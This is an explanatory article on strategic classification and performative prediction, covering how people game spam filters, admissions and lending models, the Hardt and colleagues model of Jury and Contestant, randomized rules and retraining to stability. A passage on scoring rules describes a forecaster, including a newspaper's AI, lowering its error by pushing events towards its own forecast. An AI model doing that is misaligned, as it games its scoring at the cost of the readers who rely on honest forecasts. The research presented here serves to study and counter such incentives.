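# Predictive AI systems and the people who manipulate what they predict

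## How people interfere with predictions, and why accuracy tests miss it

A predictive AI system uses records of earlier cases to estimate something unknown about a new one. Banks use these systems to judge whether an applicant will repay a loan, card companies use them to flag payments that look fraudulent, and some universities and employers use them to sort applications. Betting odds are also predictions, as are prices on prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if a stated event happens.

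Many of these predictions concern people who care about the result, such as a loan applicant or a thief using a stolen card. Researchers use the term *agent* for a person or group whose choices affect the data or events that a system predicts, and who has a stake in the result. When agents act on that stake, even a system with an excellent record can go badly wrong. Computer scientists study this problem under names such as "strategic classification" and "incentive-aware machine learning", and economists encountered it decades earlier.

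### How engineers train and test a model

Suppose a lender has records of 10,000 past loans. Each record holds facts from the time of the application, such as the borrower's income and number of credit cards, and shows whether the borrower repaid. The application facts are the *features*, and the outcome is the *label*. The lender's engineers set 2,000 records aside and run a learning program on the other 8,000, the *training data*. The program adjusts a formula until its outputs match the known labels as closely as possible. The finished formula is the model. A model that sorts cases into groups, such as "lend" and "do not lend", is a *classifier*.

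A flexible formula can match its training data by memorising random details, so a good match is weak evidence that it will predict new cases well. The engineers therefore apply the model to the 2,000 records they set aside, the *test data*, and count how often it predicts the outcome correctly. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) calls this the holdout method. Practitioners hope the test data will act as a fresh sample and so give a fair estimate of the model's errors.

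Accuracy can be misleading when a detector looks for something rare. Suppose that 100 out of 100,000 card payments are fraudulent, a *base rate* of 0.1 percent. A detector that never flags anything is right 99.9 percent of the time but useless. Another detector catches 90 of the frauds but also flags 1 percent of the honest payments. Those 999 mistaken flags are *false positives*, and because of them only about one flag in twelve points to a real fraud.

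Even a careful count is informative about the future only if the future resembles the past. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) starts from the assumption that later cases follow the same distribution as the training data, meaning that each combination of features and label appears about as often as before. A difference between the training data and the data in use is called a *distribution shift*. The standard theory of machine learning does not account for shifts that the model itself causes, because it treats the process that generates the data as "impervious" to predictions (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023, *Performative Prediction*).

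### What held-out data cannot contain

Hardt and colleagues illustrate the problem with an example from school admissions. Studies have found that pupils from homes with many books do better at school, so the number of books seems useful for predicting how well an applicant will do. But books are cheap, and parents who learn that the number counts can fill an attic with books that nobody reads.

Suppose 160 of 200 past applicants from homes with many books, or 80 percent, did well. The school checks the pattern on records it held back, finds 80 percent again, and begins to use it. The next year 200 similar families apply, along with 200 others who bought books just for the application. In the first group 160 children do well, but in the second only 80 do, so the success rate among all 400 applicants with many books is 60 percent. The held-out records could not have revealed this problem,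 because the families in them had no reason to buy books for show. A larger test set would only have made the 80 percent estimate more precise.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give notation for the gap. Let Risk(θ, D) be the average error of a model θ on data with distribution D, and let D(θ) be the distribution that arises once θ is in use. The school needs to know Risk(θ, D(θ)), but its test estimates Risk(θ, D(φ)), where φ is the rule that was in force when the records were made. The first quantity minus the second is the effect of people's reaction to the new model, which records from before the switch do not in general show. Prediction that changes its own target in this way is called *performative prediction*. The term also covers unintended effects, as when drivers crowd onto a road because a traffic service forecast that it would be clear.

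Held-out data can contain some manipulation. A collection of old spam, for instance, includes tricks that spammers used against old filters, so a test on it measures how well a new filter handles those tricks, but not how spammers will react to the new filter. A live trial may capture some of that reaction if it lasts long enough for spammers to work out the filter's rule and respond.

### Four routes of interference

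The parents with the attic use the most direct method, which is to change the features. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (Podimata, 2025) gives other examples, such as opening extra credit accounts before applying for a loan, or switching schools to rise in the class ranking. Such a change is *gaming* if the underlying quality stays the same. A student who studies harder also ends up with better features, but this is *improvement*, which a school has good reason to welcome.

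People who evade a detector are doing something the system exists to stop. A spammer who writes "fr3e" for "free" wants the filter to pass an illegitimate message as an ordinary one. The disguise must not defeat the purpose of the act, however. Hardt and colleagues point out that a spammer who deletes the link to malicious software has removed the reason for sending the message.

An agent can also cause or prevent the predicted event without changing the data. Suppose two colleagues bet on whether Monday's meeting will run past noon, and one of them keeps asking questions until it does. With the opposite bet, the same person could have cut the discussion short. The forecast may have been reasonable given the information available, but one participant was able to make it wrong.

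People can win a bet by corrupting the record of an event without changing the event. Suppose two neighbours bet on whether the temperature will reach 30 degrees, and one of them warms the thermometer with a hand. A later section describes a case involving a weather sensor in Paris and much larger sums. The record or instrument that decides who wins is called the *resolution source*, and it can be a person's written account. Techdirt's *Prediction Markets Promised Better Information* (2026) recounts how, in March 2026, the journalist Emanuel Fabian reported that an Iranian missile had struck open ground outside Jerusalem. Bettors on the prediction market Polymarket had staked more than $14 million on a question about Iranian strikes, and its rules did not count intercepted missiles. Some who stood to lose pressed Fabian to change the report, and one sent death threats with deadlines.

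Causing an event and falsifying its record are both *outcome manipulation*, but they damage the data differently. The record of a staged event is true but misleading about how such events normally happen. A false record corrupts the *ground truth*, the reliable knowledge of what happened that engineers use to check predictions. A later test would then count a correct prediction as an error, and a later model would be trained on the false record.

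Trading on inside information differs from these kinds of interference because it exploits an outcome without altering it. An employee who knows that a product launch has slipped and bets against the announced date doesn't change the features, the event or the record, and the bet may even make the market price more accurate. In practice, insider trading and manipulation can be hard to tell apart, because a large, well-timed bet could come from someone who knew the result or from someone who arranged it.

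### How strategic change differs from drift and from error

Every model makes random errors. Two borrowers with identical records may behave differently because one falls ill, and a test on past data measures such errors well. Natural drift is more serious. Incomes rise and habits change, so a formula from five years ago fits less and less well, even though nobody is trying to defeat it.

Drift can do great harm by itself. Google Flu Trends used what people typed into the search engine to predict the official flu reports of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). In February 2013 it was predicting more than double the share of doctor visits for flu-like illness that the CDC estimated, according to *The Parable of Google Flu* (Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, 2014). One suspected cause was a change Google made to its search engine. In 2012 it began suggesting diagnoses to people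 who searched for symptoms such as a cough, which may have prompted more searches about flu, according to BuzzFeed News' *What If Google Can't Predict Flu Outbreaks?* Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues concluded that continually recalibrating the model and adding the CDC's delayed figures would have substantially improved it. That remedy suits drift because nobody has an interest in undoing it.

People with a stake in a prediction react to the model itself. *Strategic ML* (Rosenfeld, 2024) contrasts this with ordinary shifts in the data by picturing a classifier as a line, with approved applicants on one side and refused applicants on the other. Researchers usually assume that an ordinary shift leaves the new data somewhere near the old. In the textbook case of strategic behaviour, only the applicants in a band just short of the line move, and they move exactly as far as the line. For those farther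 back, the change would cost more than the loan is worth, and those already across have no need to move. If the lender draws the line elsewhere, a different band moves. The errors therefore collect at the line between approval and refusal.

People also look for the features that are easiest to change, so the damage is greatest when a model relies on features like the number of books. They can do this again after the model is repaired. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (Cofone and Strandburg, 2026) cites research on Uber drivers who used online communities to coordinate and game the company's system. Uber found some of the loopholes and had to keep updating the system to make gaming harder.

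### Two early statements of the problem

Charles Goodhart, then an economist at the Bank of England, described the idea for a 1975 conference in Australia. Central banks had been setting policy using statistical relations between money, incomes and interest rates. Goodhart noticed that the relation that broke down worst was almost always the one for the measure of money the central bank had chosen. Goodhart's law, which the memoir *Whither Now?* calls a "jocular footnote", holds that a statistical regularity will collapse once a government relies on it for control.

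The Lucas critique comes from *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), in which the American economist Robert Lucas argued that a forecasting model's equations summarise decisions people make under existing policies, so a new policy changes both the decisions and the equations. A good record of short-term forecasts is therefore no evidence that the model can predict the effects of a different policy.

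Lucas's conclusion applies almost unchanged to the admissions office. A test on past pupils measures how well the number of books predicted success under the old rule, but the school wants to know how well it will predict success under the new one.

### The blind spot, and how much it matters

Accuracy tests can miss manipulation because they use data from before people reacted to the system. Designers can still foresee reactions by asking what people want, what they know about the rule and how hard it would be for them to change what it measures. For example, if a model counts the books people own, a designer who knows that second-hand books are cheap can foresee people filling their attics with them. Monitoring after launch helps only when the true outcome becomes known. A loan may take years to fail, and a fixed match that nobody reports is recorded as an honest one.

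There are good reasons to doubt that people exploit the blind spot often enough to matter. Cofone and Strandburg argue that serious gaming needs four conditions at once. The feature must be a loose stand-in for the quality of interest, people must be able to change it, the change must be worth making, and it must raise the score without raising the quality. People can't change their age or erase a criminal record, for example, and in a model with many variables, applicants may not be able to tell which combination of changes would help. Cofone and Strandburg add that institutions have a motive to exaggerate the danger, because keeping a rule secret also hides its mistakes.

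Podimata lists field studies from economics, computer science and public policy that document strategic adaptation. Much of the technical literature has less evidence behind it. Rosenfeld describes experiments in the area as "semi-synthetic", which generally means they use real records with simulated reactions. *Beyond Rational Illusion* (2026) cites recent evidence that real people manipulate predictions in ways that differ substantially from the calculating behaviour the models assume.

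Counting cases is difficult too. *Strategic Classification With Externalities* (2024) observes that if only a handful of students embellish their applications, the pattern may be too faint to detect, whereas many applicants all claiming to be top of the class will stand out and invite an audit. Known cases may therefore over-represent clumsy attempts and those made by many people at once. A count of cases also does not measure harm. Gaming wastes the effort of those who do it and gives some of them benefits they have not earned, while the defences also harm honest people, like the 999 customers whose payments the detector flagged. How often people interfere and how much harm they cause need to be studied in particular cases, preferably ones where somebody eventually established what happened.

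## Strategic classification: a published rule and the applicants who respond to it

Strategic classification is the study of how to choose a rule when the people it sorts can see it and change their data in response. Computer scientists first studied the problem in spam filtering, and later in school and loan applications.

### Spam filtering as a game

In the early 2000s the standard method for filtering email was naive Bayes. Engineers counted how often each word appeared in old spam and in old legitimate mail. Words more common in spam raised a message's score, and words more common in legitimate mail lowered it. The filter blocked messages whose score passed a threshold. Spammers soon learned to pad their messages with words common in legitimate mail.

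*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) models the contest as a game between Classifier, a spam filter, and Adversary, a spammer. The spammer earns a fixed reward for each spam message that gets through and pays a cost for each change to it. In one version the reward is 20 and each added word costs 1, so the spammer will add at most 20 words. The spammer knows the filter's score for every word, so the best plan is to add the words that subtract the most points until the message's total falls below the filter's threshold, and to leave the message alone if 20 words are not enough.

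A spam filter can compute in advance how spammers would disguise their messages. For each message that arrives, the filter adds up the probabilities of all the spam messages whose easiest disguise would look exactly like it. An innocent-looking message can then count as probable spam if a disguised spam message would look the same.

Dalvi and colleagues tested both filters on 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. With unaltered spam, the ordinary filter missed 94 of the 481. When a simulated spammer added words, the ordinary filter missed all of them, while the improved filter missed 93 and blocked no legitimate mail. When the spammer could only replace words with synonyms, the ordinary filter missed 408 and the improved one missed 164.

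These results rest on the strong assumptions that the designers of the improved filter knew exactly how the spammer would calculate and that the spammer did not suspect the filter had changed. When Dalvi and colleagues let the two sides respond to each other for more rounds, the filter's performance kept swinging between two levels. Words that spammers had added became signs of spam, so spammers dropped them, and the words looked legitimate again.

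Brückner and Scheffer (2011), in *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, paid more attention to who moves first. An email provider has to deploy a filter before spammers react to it, and spammers can then test messages against it. Economists call this a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a move and a follower sees it and responds. A sensible leader anticipates that response when choosing the first move. Brückner and Scheffer also objected to assuming that the follower only wants to harm the leader. A fraudster wants profit and gains nothing from the provider's losses as such, so a filter built for the worst possible attack is too pessimistic.

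They compared several filters on four collections of real email, sorted by date. They trained each filter on 400 messages drawn from the 4,000 oldest and tested it on the later ones. On the three collections that covered several years, the two better Stackelberg filters beat ordinary ones. On the fourth, which covered about three months of 2007, they had little advantage, probably because the mail had hardly changed. The advantage also shrank with more training messages, and the Stackelberg filters took longer to train.

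The spammers in these collections were real, so the evidence is stronger than a simulation would provide. But they were reacting to earlier filters, so the result suggests only that a filter designed to anticipate spammers' reactions holds up better over time.

### Jury and Contestant

A spam filter's designers can treat nearly everyone who responds to it as an opponent, but many of the applicants who respond to a school's admissions rule deserve a place. The 2015 paper by Hardt and colleagues introduced a model that covers both cases, in which the decision-maker is called Jury and the person being judged is called Contestant.

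Each Contestant has true features x. The true label h(x) is +1 for a qualified person and −1 for an unqualified one. Jury publishes a classifier f, which gives +1 (accept) or −1 (refuse) for any set of features. Contestant sees f and may present different features y at a *manipulation cost* of c(x, y). The *best response*, written Δ(x), is

Δ(x) = the y that maximises f(y) − c(x, y).

Acceptance instead of refusal raises f from −1 to +1, a gain of 2. Contestant therefore changes features only if some accepted y costs less than 2 to reach, and picks the cheapest. Jury's payoff is its accuracy after everyone has responded:

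Pr[h(x) = f(Δ(x))].

The formula applies h to the original features and f to the altered ones. In this model, changing one's features never makes an unqualified person qualified, so the model covers gaming but not improvement, which the next section covers. Ordinary machine learning instead maximises Pr[h(x) = f(x)], which assumes that people don't change their features in response to the classifier. Hardt and colleagues call the best payoff that any published classifier can reach the *strategic maximum*.

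### A worked example

Suppose that 101 people apply to a course, one with each whole-number score from 0 to 100, and that those with 50 or more are qualified. Acceptance is worth 1 to every applicant. Each extra point costs 0.1, perhaps for coaching that raises the score without teaching anything useful. Suppose also that an applicant who would exactly break even pays for the coaching. (Hardt and colleagues assume that such a person stays put, which would shift the results below by one point.)

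An applicant will raise their score by at most ten points, since ten points cost 1, which is what admission is worth. If the school sets the cut-off at 50, everyone from 40 up gets in, including ten unqualified applicants. If the school raises the cut-off to 60, an applicant with 50 will still add the ten points needed, but an applicant with 49 won't, because eleven points would cost 1.1. The school then admits everyone from 50 up and nobody else, so it makes no mistakes.

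The ten applicants with scores from 50 to 59 deserve acceptance but now have to spend something to get it. The one with a score of 50 spends 1.0 on an acceptance worth 1.0 and ends up no better off than if the school had rejected them. The table gives the results for four cut-offs.

| Cut-off | Who gets in | Mistakes | Paid by unqualified applicants | Paid by qualified applicants | Social burden |
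|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 40 and up | 10 unqualified accepted | 5.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 55 | 45 and up | 5 unqualified accepted | 4.0 | 1.5 | 0.03 |
| 60 | 50 and up | none | 0 | 5.5 | 0.11 |
| 65 | 55 and up | 5 qualified refused | 0 | 5.5 | 0.24 |

Raising the cut-off shifts spending on coaching from applicants who don't deserve a place to applicants who do. The total is 5.5 in every row, so the waste doesn't fall.

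### The burden on qualified applicants

The last column of the table measures what Milli, Miller and colleagues named *social burden* in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (2018). It is the average, over qualified people only, of the lowest cost at which each could win acceptance:

B₊(f) = E[ min c(x, x′) over all x′ that f accepts | y = 1 ].

Here y = 1 means that the person is qualified. With the cut-off at 60, the ten lowest-scoring qualified applicants need a total of 5.5 and the other 41 need nothing, so the average over all 51 is 0.11.

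Milli and colleagues preferred this measure to one based on people's final gains because it assumes less about behaviour. The cost of reaching the cut-off is the same whether or not a person works out the best response or acts on it. They proved a general trade-off between the institution's accuracy and the burden on individuals, which appears in the example between the cut-offs of 50 and 60.

Braverman and Garg (2020), in *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification*, count only what qualified people actually spend, and call it the "cost of strategy". This measure differs from social burden at a cut-off of 65. Applicants with scores from 50 to 54 would need to spend between 1.1 and 1.5 to get in, so they spend nothing and are refused. Social burden includes the cost that deterred them, which the cost of strategy leaves out. Braverman and Garg argue that a high burden on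 qualified people far below the line may reflect a poor choice of features rather than gaming. But social burden seems more useful to a school that wants to know whom its rule hurts, because it counts the deterred applicants.

The burden can also fall unevenly. Suppose a second group of applicants has the same range of scores but pays 0.2 a point, because its members live far from any coaching. With the cut-off at 60, they will pay for only five points, so the school refuses those with 50 to 54. The social burden on this group is 0.22, twice that on the first. A cut-off of 55 would classify the second group correctly, but it would admit five unqualified people from the first.

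If the school must use one cut-off and wants the fewest mistakes overall, it will choose the one that suits the larger group. Braverman and Garg proved a result of this kind for bell-shaped score distributions and moderate differences in cost. The school judges the smaller group less accurately whether its members pay more or less for coaching than the majority. This does not always hurt the smaller group, because when its coaching is cheaper, the school's errors are to admit unqualified members.

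A common fairness check called equality of opportunity requires the classifier to accept the same share of qualified people in each group. *Revisiting (Un)Fairness in Recourse by Minimizing Worst-Case Social Burden* (2025) points out that this does not guarantee a small gap between groups in social burden, the average effort qualified people need to be accepted. A lender might wrongly refuse a tenth of the qualified people in each of two groups, but the people refused in one group might need only a trivial change to be accepted, while those in the other need years of saving.

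### Why the best rule is a shifted cut-off

The example has only one feature, but Hardt and colleagues proved that the same solution works with many features if costs have a form they call *separable*:

c(x, y) = max{0, c₂(y) − c₁(x)}.

In the simplest case, c₁ and c₂ are the same function, which assigns a number to every possible set of features, or profile. Moving to a profile with a higher number costs the difference between the two numbers, and any other move costs nothing. In the example, the number assigned to a score is 0.1 times the score.

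With costs like these, anyone can exchange a profile for another of the same price at no cost, so no published rule can separate two applicants whose true profiles have the same price, however different they look. Suppose Jury publishes a complicated rule, and the lowest-priced profile it accepts has price p. Every applicant whose true profile has a price above p − 2 will be accepted, switching to that profile if necessary. Jury would accept exactly the same people by accepting every profile with a price of at least p, so it only needs to find the best value of p.

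The algorithm finds the cut-off from past cases with known labels, recorded before anyone had a reason to game the rule. For each possible cut-off s, it counts everyone whose true price is above s − 2 as accepted and compares this with the labels. It keeps the s with the fewest mistakes. The search is quick because m cases allow at most m + 1 different results. The theorem is that, with enough cases, the chosen rule's accuracy will very probably be within a small margin of the strategic maximum. This holds for any true labelling h, even one too complicated for a computer to learn in reasonable time, because Jury only has to find the best cut-off, not h itself.

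If qualified and unqualified people often have profiles with the same cost, the strategic maximum is itself low, and the theorem guarantees only a result close to that maximum. Separable costs are also a simplification. When they add up across features, they imply that a family could offset the cost of better marks by giving up its books.

Later work explained why so few cases are enough. Statisticians measure the flexibility of a family of rules by its VC-dimension, the largest number of cases that the rules can sort in every possible way, and a more flexible family needs more data. *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (Sundaram, Vullikanti and colleagues, 2021) defined a version of this measure that counts the results after people have responded, and showed that it is never more than 2 when costs are separable. For rules that draw a straight line through d features, the new measure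 is at most d + 1 if a given change costs everyone the same. If that cost can vary from person to person in any way, the measure is infinite even with two features, and the guarantee no longer holds.

Finding a good rule can also take too much computation. Hardt and colleagues constructed cases in which every move costs either 1.5, which is low enough to be worthwhile, or 2.5, which is not. They showed that finding a nearly optimal rule in these cases is as hard as deciding whether a complex logical formula can be true, a problem for which nobody knows a method that is always fast. This holds even if Jury knows everyone's correct label. Intermediate cases have several separable price lists, such as one for coaching and another for hiring an impostor, and each applicant uses whichever is cheaper. The algorithm still works, but its running time grows exponentially with the number of lists.

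### The test on spam reviews

Hardt and colleagues tried their algorithm on 7,076 "tips", short reviews of places that users had posted on Apontador, a Brazilian social network. Half were labeled spam. They kept the 15 of the 60 recorded features that best separated spam from the rest, including the number of web links, the number of words and the author's number of followers.

Hardt and colleagues set the costs based on what a spammer would lose by making each change. Removing a link, removing a phone number and gaining followers each got a coefficient of 1, while adding words or capital letters got 0.1. They described these values as rather arbitrary. For comparison, they used a linear support vector machine, a standard method that separates two groups with a straight boundary and had done well on the same data.

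The comparison would have been too easy if the simulated spammers had followed the assumed costs exactly, so the researchers deliberately gave the algorithm the wrong costs. They altered the coefficients at random and added a term to the spammers' true costs that the algorithm's formula could not represent. They also varied how far spammers were willing to move. The new classifier was more accurate than the standard one even when its assumed costs were far from the true ones and spammers moved only a little. A hybrid that included the standard classifier's score among its features often did better still.

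The test shows that the method tolerates moderate errors in the assumed costs. However, it used real reviews with simulated responses, in which every spammer saw the classifier and calculated a best response to it.

### Rules that use chance

Raising the cut-off works only if the scale extends far enough. Suppose coaching in the earlier example costs 0.01 a point. Every applicant would then be willing to buy up to 100 extra points, so even a cut-off of 100 excludes nobody. Braverman and Garg showed that Jury can sometimes do better in such cases by leaving part of the decision to chance.

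In their smallest example, half the population has a score of 1 and is unqualified, and the other half has a score of 2 and is qualified. Moving from 1 to 2 costs 0.5, and acceptance is worth 1. If Jury accepts only people with a 2, everyone with a 1 moves up and gets in, so Jury is right about half the people, the same as if it accepted or refused everybody. If Jury instead accepts every 2 and accepts each 1 with probability one half, moving up raises a person's chance from 0.5 to 1. That gain of 0.5 does not exceed the cost, so nobody moves. Jury is then right about all the 2s and half the 1s, an accuracy of 0.75.

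Braverman and Garg define a rule's efficiency as its accuracy minus what qualified people spend on gaming. They prove that, under mild conditions on costs, some rule with the highest possible efficiency gives nobody a reason to change anything. Under that rule, the chance of acceptance rises with the score, but never faster than the cost of raising the score.

The original 101 applicants pay 0.1 a point for coaching and buy it even when they would only break even. To deter them, the school has to make the chance of admission rise by slightly less than a tenth per point. The chance could go from almost zero at a score of 45 to almost 1 at 55. The school would then expect about 2.5 mistakes, compared with none under the cut-off of 60, and a qualified applicant with a score of 50 would have only an even chance of getting in. But nobody would pay for coaching, and qualified applicants would save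 the total of 5.5 they spent before. Whether that is better depends on how one weighs a wrong decision against a wasted fee.

Braverman and Garg acknowledge that lotteries have practical drawbacks. The law may require that people with identical records get identical results. Applicants also may not trust Jury to keep the lottery. Once nobody has changed their features, Jury could be more accurate by switching to a plain cut-off at the true standard, and applicants who expect this will start gaming again. Braverman and Garg proved that Jury has this incentive whenever a random rule beats every fixed one. Where many colleges admit students from the same pool, each has little reason to keep its lottery for the good of the whole.

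Their remedy is to put the randomness into the measurement. Suppose that people who are really 1s show up as 2s half the time, as a student might on a test that depends partly on luck, and that real 2s always show up as 2s. Jury accepts every 2 it sees. A real 1 already has an even chance of being accepted, so giving up 0.5 to make acceptance certain isn't worth it, and accuracy is again 0.75. Jury doesn't have to keep a promise, because it cannot tell which 2s are really 1s.

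Noise can also improve fairness. In the model with two groups, where one group can game the rule more easily than the other, enough noise removes everyone's reason to game, so that difference stops mattering and accuracy becomes equal across the groups. In some cases overall accuracy also rises. This happens only when there is serious gaming to prevent, because with honest applicants a noisier measurement can only make decisions worse.

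### Neural networks

Most of this theory concerns simple rules, such as a cut-off or a straight line, but many modern predictors are neural networks, which can draw boundaries of almost any shape. *Strategic Classification with Non-Linear Classifiers* (Trachtenberg and Rosenfeld, 2025) found that networks lose this flexibility once people respond. The example with scores shows how this can happen. Suppose the school accepts everyone from 60 up except those with scores from 70 to 72. Applicants in the gap will buy a point or two, or deliberately drop a few, and get in. No rule can keep out a small pocket of people who can easily move to where they would be accepted.

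Networks also make it harder to predict the response. With a straight boundary and a simple cost function, a formula gives each person's best move, the shortest path to the line. There is no general formula for a curved boundary. An earlier approximation moved simulated people towards higher network scores, weighing the gain in score against the cost of moving. But a score beyond the boundary is of no use to people who want only to be accepted. *Computing Strategic Responses to Non-Linear Classifiers* (Geary, Gao and Gouk, 2025) showed that this method moves some people too far and misses others who could have been accepted. The paper's method searches directly for the lowest-cost accepted point and discards it if it costs more than acceptance is worth.

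They applied it to Give Me Some Credit, a public data set for predicting whether borrowers will soon be in financial distress. An ordinary neural network was 73.6 percent accurate when nobody responded and 50.0 percent accurate, no better than chance, after the simulated responses. Training a network to expect those responses raised accuracy on the manipulated data by about four points, to 54.3 percent, but lowered accuracy on honest data by eleven points, to 62.5 percent. Geary and colleagues warn that a network trained this way can also wrongly refuse people who would never have thought of gaming it, leaving them to choose between manipulation and refusal.

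The same three researchers improved the training in *Non-Linear Strategic Classification Made Practical* (2026). When engineers adjust a network, applicants' best responses to it change too. The new procedure calculates that change at each step, while the simpler procedure treats the responses as fixed. Once applicants had responded, the new procedure had the highest accuracy on six of nine data sets and tied for first on a seventh. Its largest gain over an ordinary network was under five points, and several of its leads were within the margin of error. On one data set, a simpler procedure scored 86.0 percent and the new one 64.5 percent. All the networks were small and of one type, so the results may not carry over to larger or different ones.

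More worryingly, a network that looks safe when researchers test it may only have faced a weak simulated opponent. On bank customer records, the older approximation found that 0.4 percent of people could game an ordinary network, while the new method found 12.8 percent. Both methods keep only moves that succeed and are worth making, so each figure is a minimum. On one of the nine data sets, the older method found slightly more, so the new one misses some moves too.

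### Costs, information and calculation

The basic model assumes that Jury knows what manipulation costs. Suppose the school sets its cut-off at 60 because a point costs 0.1, and then a new coaching service halves the price. Applicants can now afford twenty points, so everyone from 40 up gets in, and qualified applicants with scores in the fifties still have to pay. A cut-off of 50 would have been worse, since it would admit everyone from 30 up. If the price doubles instead, the school refuses qualified applicants with scores from 50 to 54. An approximate cost is often enough to improve on ignoring gaming, as the Apontador test also found, but the perfect result at 60 requires the exact cost.

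The basic model also assumes that everybody wants acceptance equally. Sundaram and colleagues give a counterexample from early in the COVID-19 pandemic, when simple rules decided who should get a test. People who could work from home often wanted a test, while some people on low incomes without paid leave preferred to avoid one for fear of losing their pay. If people can want opposite results, finding the best straight-line rule becomes computationally hard in general, even when a given change is equally difficult for everyone.

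Full information is another strong assumption. Dalvi and colleagues thought it unlikely in practice, though they expected each side to make a rough guess about the other. Brückner and Scheffer defended it as the cautious choice for spam, because a sender can learn a good deal by probing the filter. A loan applicant, who may apply once in several years, has far fewer chances to learn. Geary and colleagues list studies that relax the assumptions about information or costs, but note that these cover only linear rules and mostly use small, artificial data sets.

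The assumption that people calculate their best response matters most for the choice of cut-off. Suppose only half the applicants at each score in the worked example respond, and the rest send in their true scores. With the cut-off at 50, five unqualified applicants get in. With the cut-off at 60, the school keeps them out but refuses five qualified applicants who did not respond. Any cut-off in between also gives five mistakes, so raising it doesn't improve accuracy, and some qualified people have to raise their scores to get in. If fewer than half respond, raising the cut-off makes the school less accurate. How many people respond, and how far they go, has to be learned from observation, as in the field experiment in Kenya that a later section describes.

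## Retraining, secrecy and real improvement as answers to gaming

A school that doesn't know how applicants will respond to a cut-off can publish one, see who applies and adjust it. It could also keep the cut-off secret, or look for one that makes studying a better choice than buying a higher score. Each of these answers to gaming works only under certain assumptions about the applicants.

### Retraining until the forecast holds

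Retraining means fitting a model again on data collected while its last version was in use. The quantity Risk(θ, D(θ)), the average error of a model θ on the data that arise once people react to it, is called the *performative risk*. When Perdomo and three colleagues introduced performative prediction in 2020, they distinguished two kinds of model a designer might want. A *performatively optimal* model has the lowest performative risk. A *performatively stable* model θ* is the best fit to the data it gives rise to:

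θ* minimises Risk(θ, D(θ*)) over all θ.

An engineer who retrains a stable model gets the same model back.

Suppose a newspaper forecasts the chance that a concert will sell out, and readers who see a high forecast hurry to buy tickets. The actual chance is 0.3 + 0.5 × the forecast. If the newspaper starts with a forecast of 0, 30 percent of concerts sell out, so it changes the forecast to 0.3. This raises the chance to 0.45. Changing the forecast to 0.45 raises the chance to 0.525, and further updates bring both towards 0.6. A forecast of 0.6 is stable because 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.6.

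The distance from 0.6 halves in every round because readers respond to a change in the forecast with a change half as large. Perdomo and colleagues proved a general version, which Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, state in terms of one number:

ρ = Lβ/α.

Here L is the sensitivity, or how far the data shift when the model changes by one unit. The smoothness β limits how much the slope of the error can change when the model or the data change, and α measures how sharply the error curves upward around its lowest point. If ρ is below 1, repeated retraining converges on a stable model. With squared error, α and β are equal, so in the concert example ρ equals the sensitivity, 0.5.

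Retraining can fail as soon as ρ reaches 1. Suppose drivers avoid a road when a traffic service predicts a jam, so that the chance of a jam is 1 minus the forecast. A forecast of 0.2 leads to jams 80 percent of the time, so the service retrains and forecasts 0.8. That leads to jams 20 percent of the time, and the forecast keeps alternating between 0.2 and 0.8. A forecast of 0.5 would be stable, but retraining never reaches it.

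The traffic service could easily find 0.5 by trial because it had only one number to choose. Anagnostides and colleagues showed that the search gets much harder for models with many parameters. When ρ is only slightly above 1, finding even an approximately stable model is as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing only their own. No known method solves that problem quickly in every case. Finding a stable model remains this hard even when the error is a squared distance and the data shift in proportion to the model. They also proved that in the worst case any method needs exponentially many rounds of retraining. Hard cases may be rare in practice, but designers have no general guarantee that retraining will settle when people react strongly. Designers can force ρ below 1 by adding a penalty that increases the curvature of the error, but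 a large penalty may remove the useful stable models.

### When a good score rewards influence

Even where retraining settles, the stable forecast may not have the lowest error. In the concert example, let p be the forecast and q = 0.3 + 0.5p the true chance. The expected squared error is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = 0.3 − 0.1p.

The stable forecast of 0.6 has an error of 0.24. A forecast of 1 raises the chance to only 0.8, so it is wrong about the chance, but its error is just 0.20. Overstating the chance adds a little to the newspaper's error, but the error falls by more because concerts have become easier to predict. A forecaster who deliberately talked up demand would lower their error in the same way.

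Squared error is a *proper scoring rule*, meaning that forecasters who cannot influence an event get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan) showed that such rules can reward manipulation when forecasters can influence the event. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) proved that under fairly mild conditions the best-scoring forecast almost never comes true as stated. For yes-or-no events, if the forecaster's influence is limited, a designer can choose a scoring rule that brings the best-scoring forecast as close as desired to one that does. The paper also proved that this is impossible with three or more outcomes.

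The best argument for retraining is that it never rewards a forecast for making the world more predictable, because in each round the engineer takes the latest data as given and fits the model to them. Oesterheld and colleagues found that repeated retraining leads to forecasts that remain accurate once published.

But there may be several stable forecasts, with very different consequences. In an example from the same paper, a newspaper's AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. The stable forecasts are 10, 60 and 90 percent. Retraining settles at 10 if it starts below 60 and at 90 if it starts above 60. The expected squared error is 0.09 at both 10 and 90, so accuracy is no reason to prefer the 10 percent forecast, under which the bank will probably survive.

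In *Joint Scoring Rules*, Hudson proposes making forecasters compete so that one's gain equals the other's loss. With the concerts, a newspaper that published a forecast of 1 would lose to a rival who saw it and privately predicted 0.8. If the newspaper published 0.6, the rival could at best tie. The newspaper gains nothing from making concerts more predictable, because that helps the rival equally. The scheme works only if the rival knows as much about readers as the newspaper does.

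### Retraining against people who want to get in

Applicants to a school care what is predicted about them, unlike concert-goers, who do not care what the newspaper predicts. Podimata points out that performative prediction assumes people's data change fairly smoothly, while other models start from what individuals want. But a small change in a strict cut-off can make an applicant give up or start paying for coaching.

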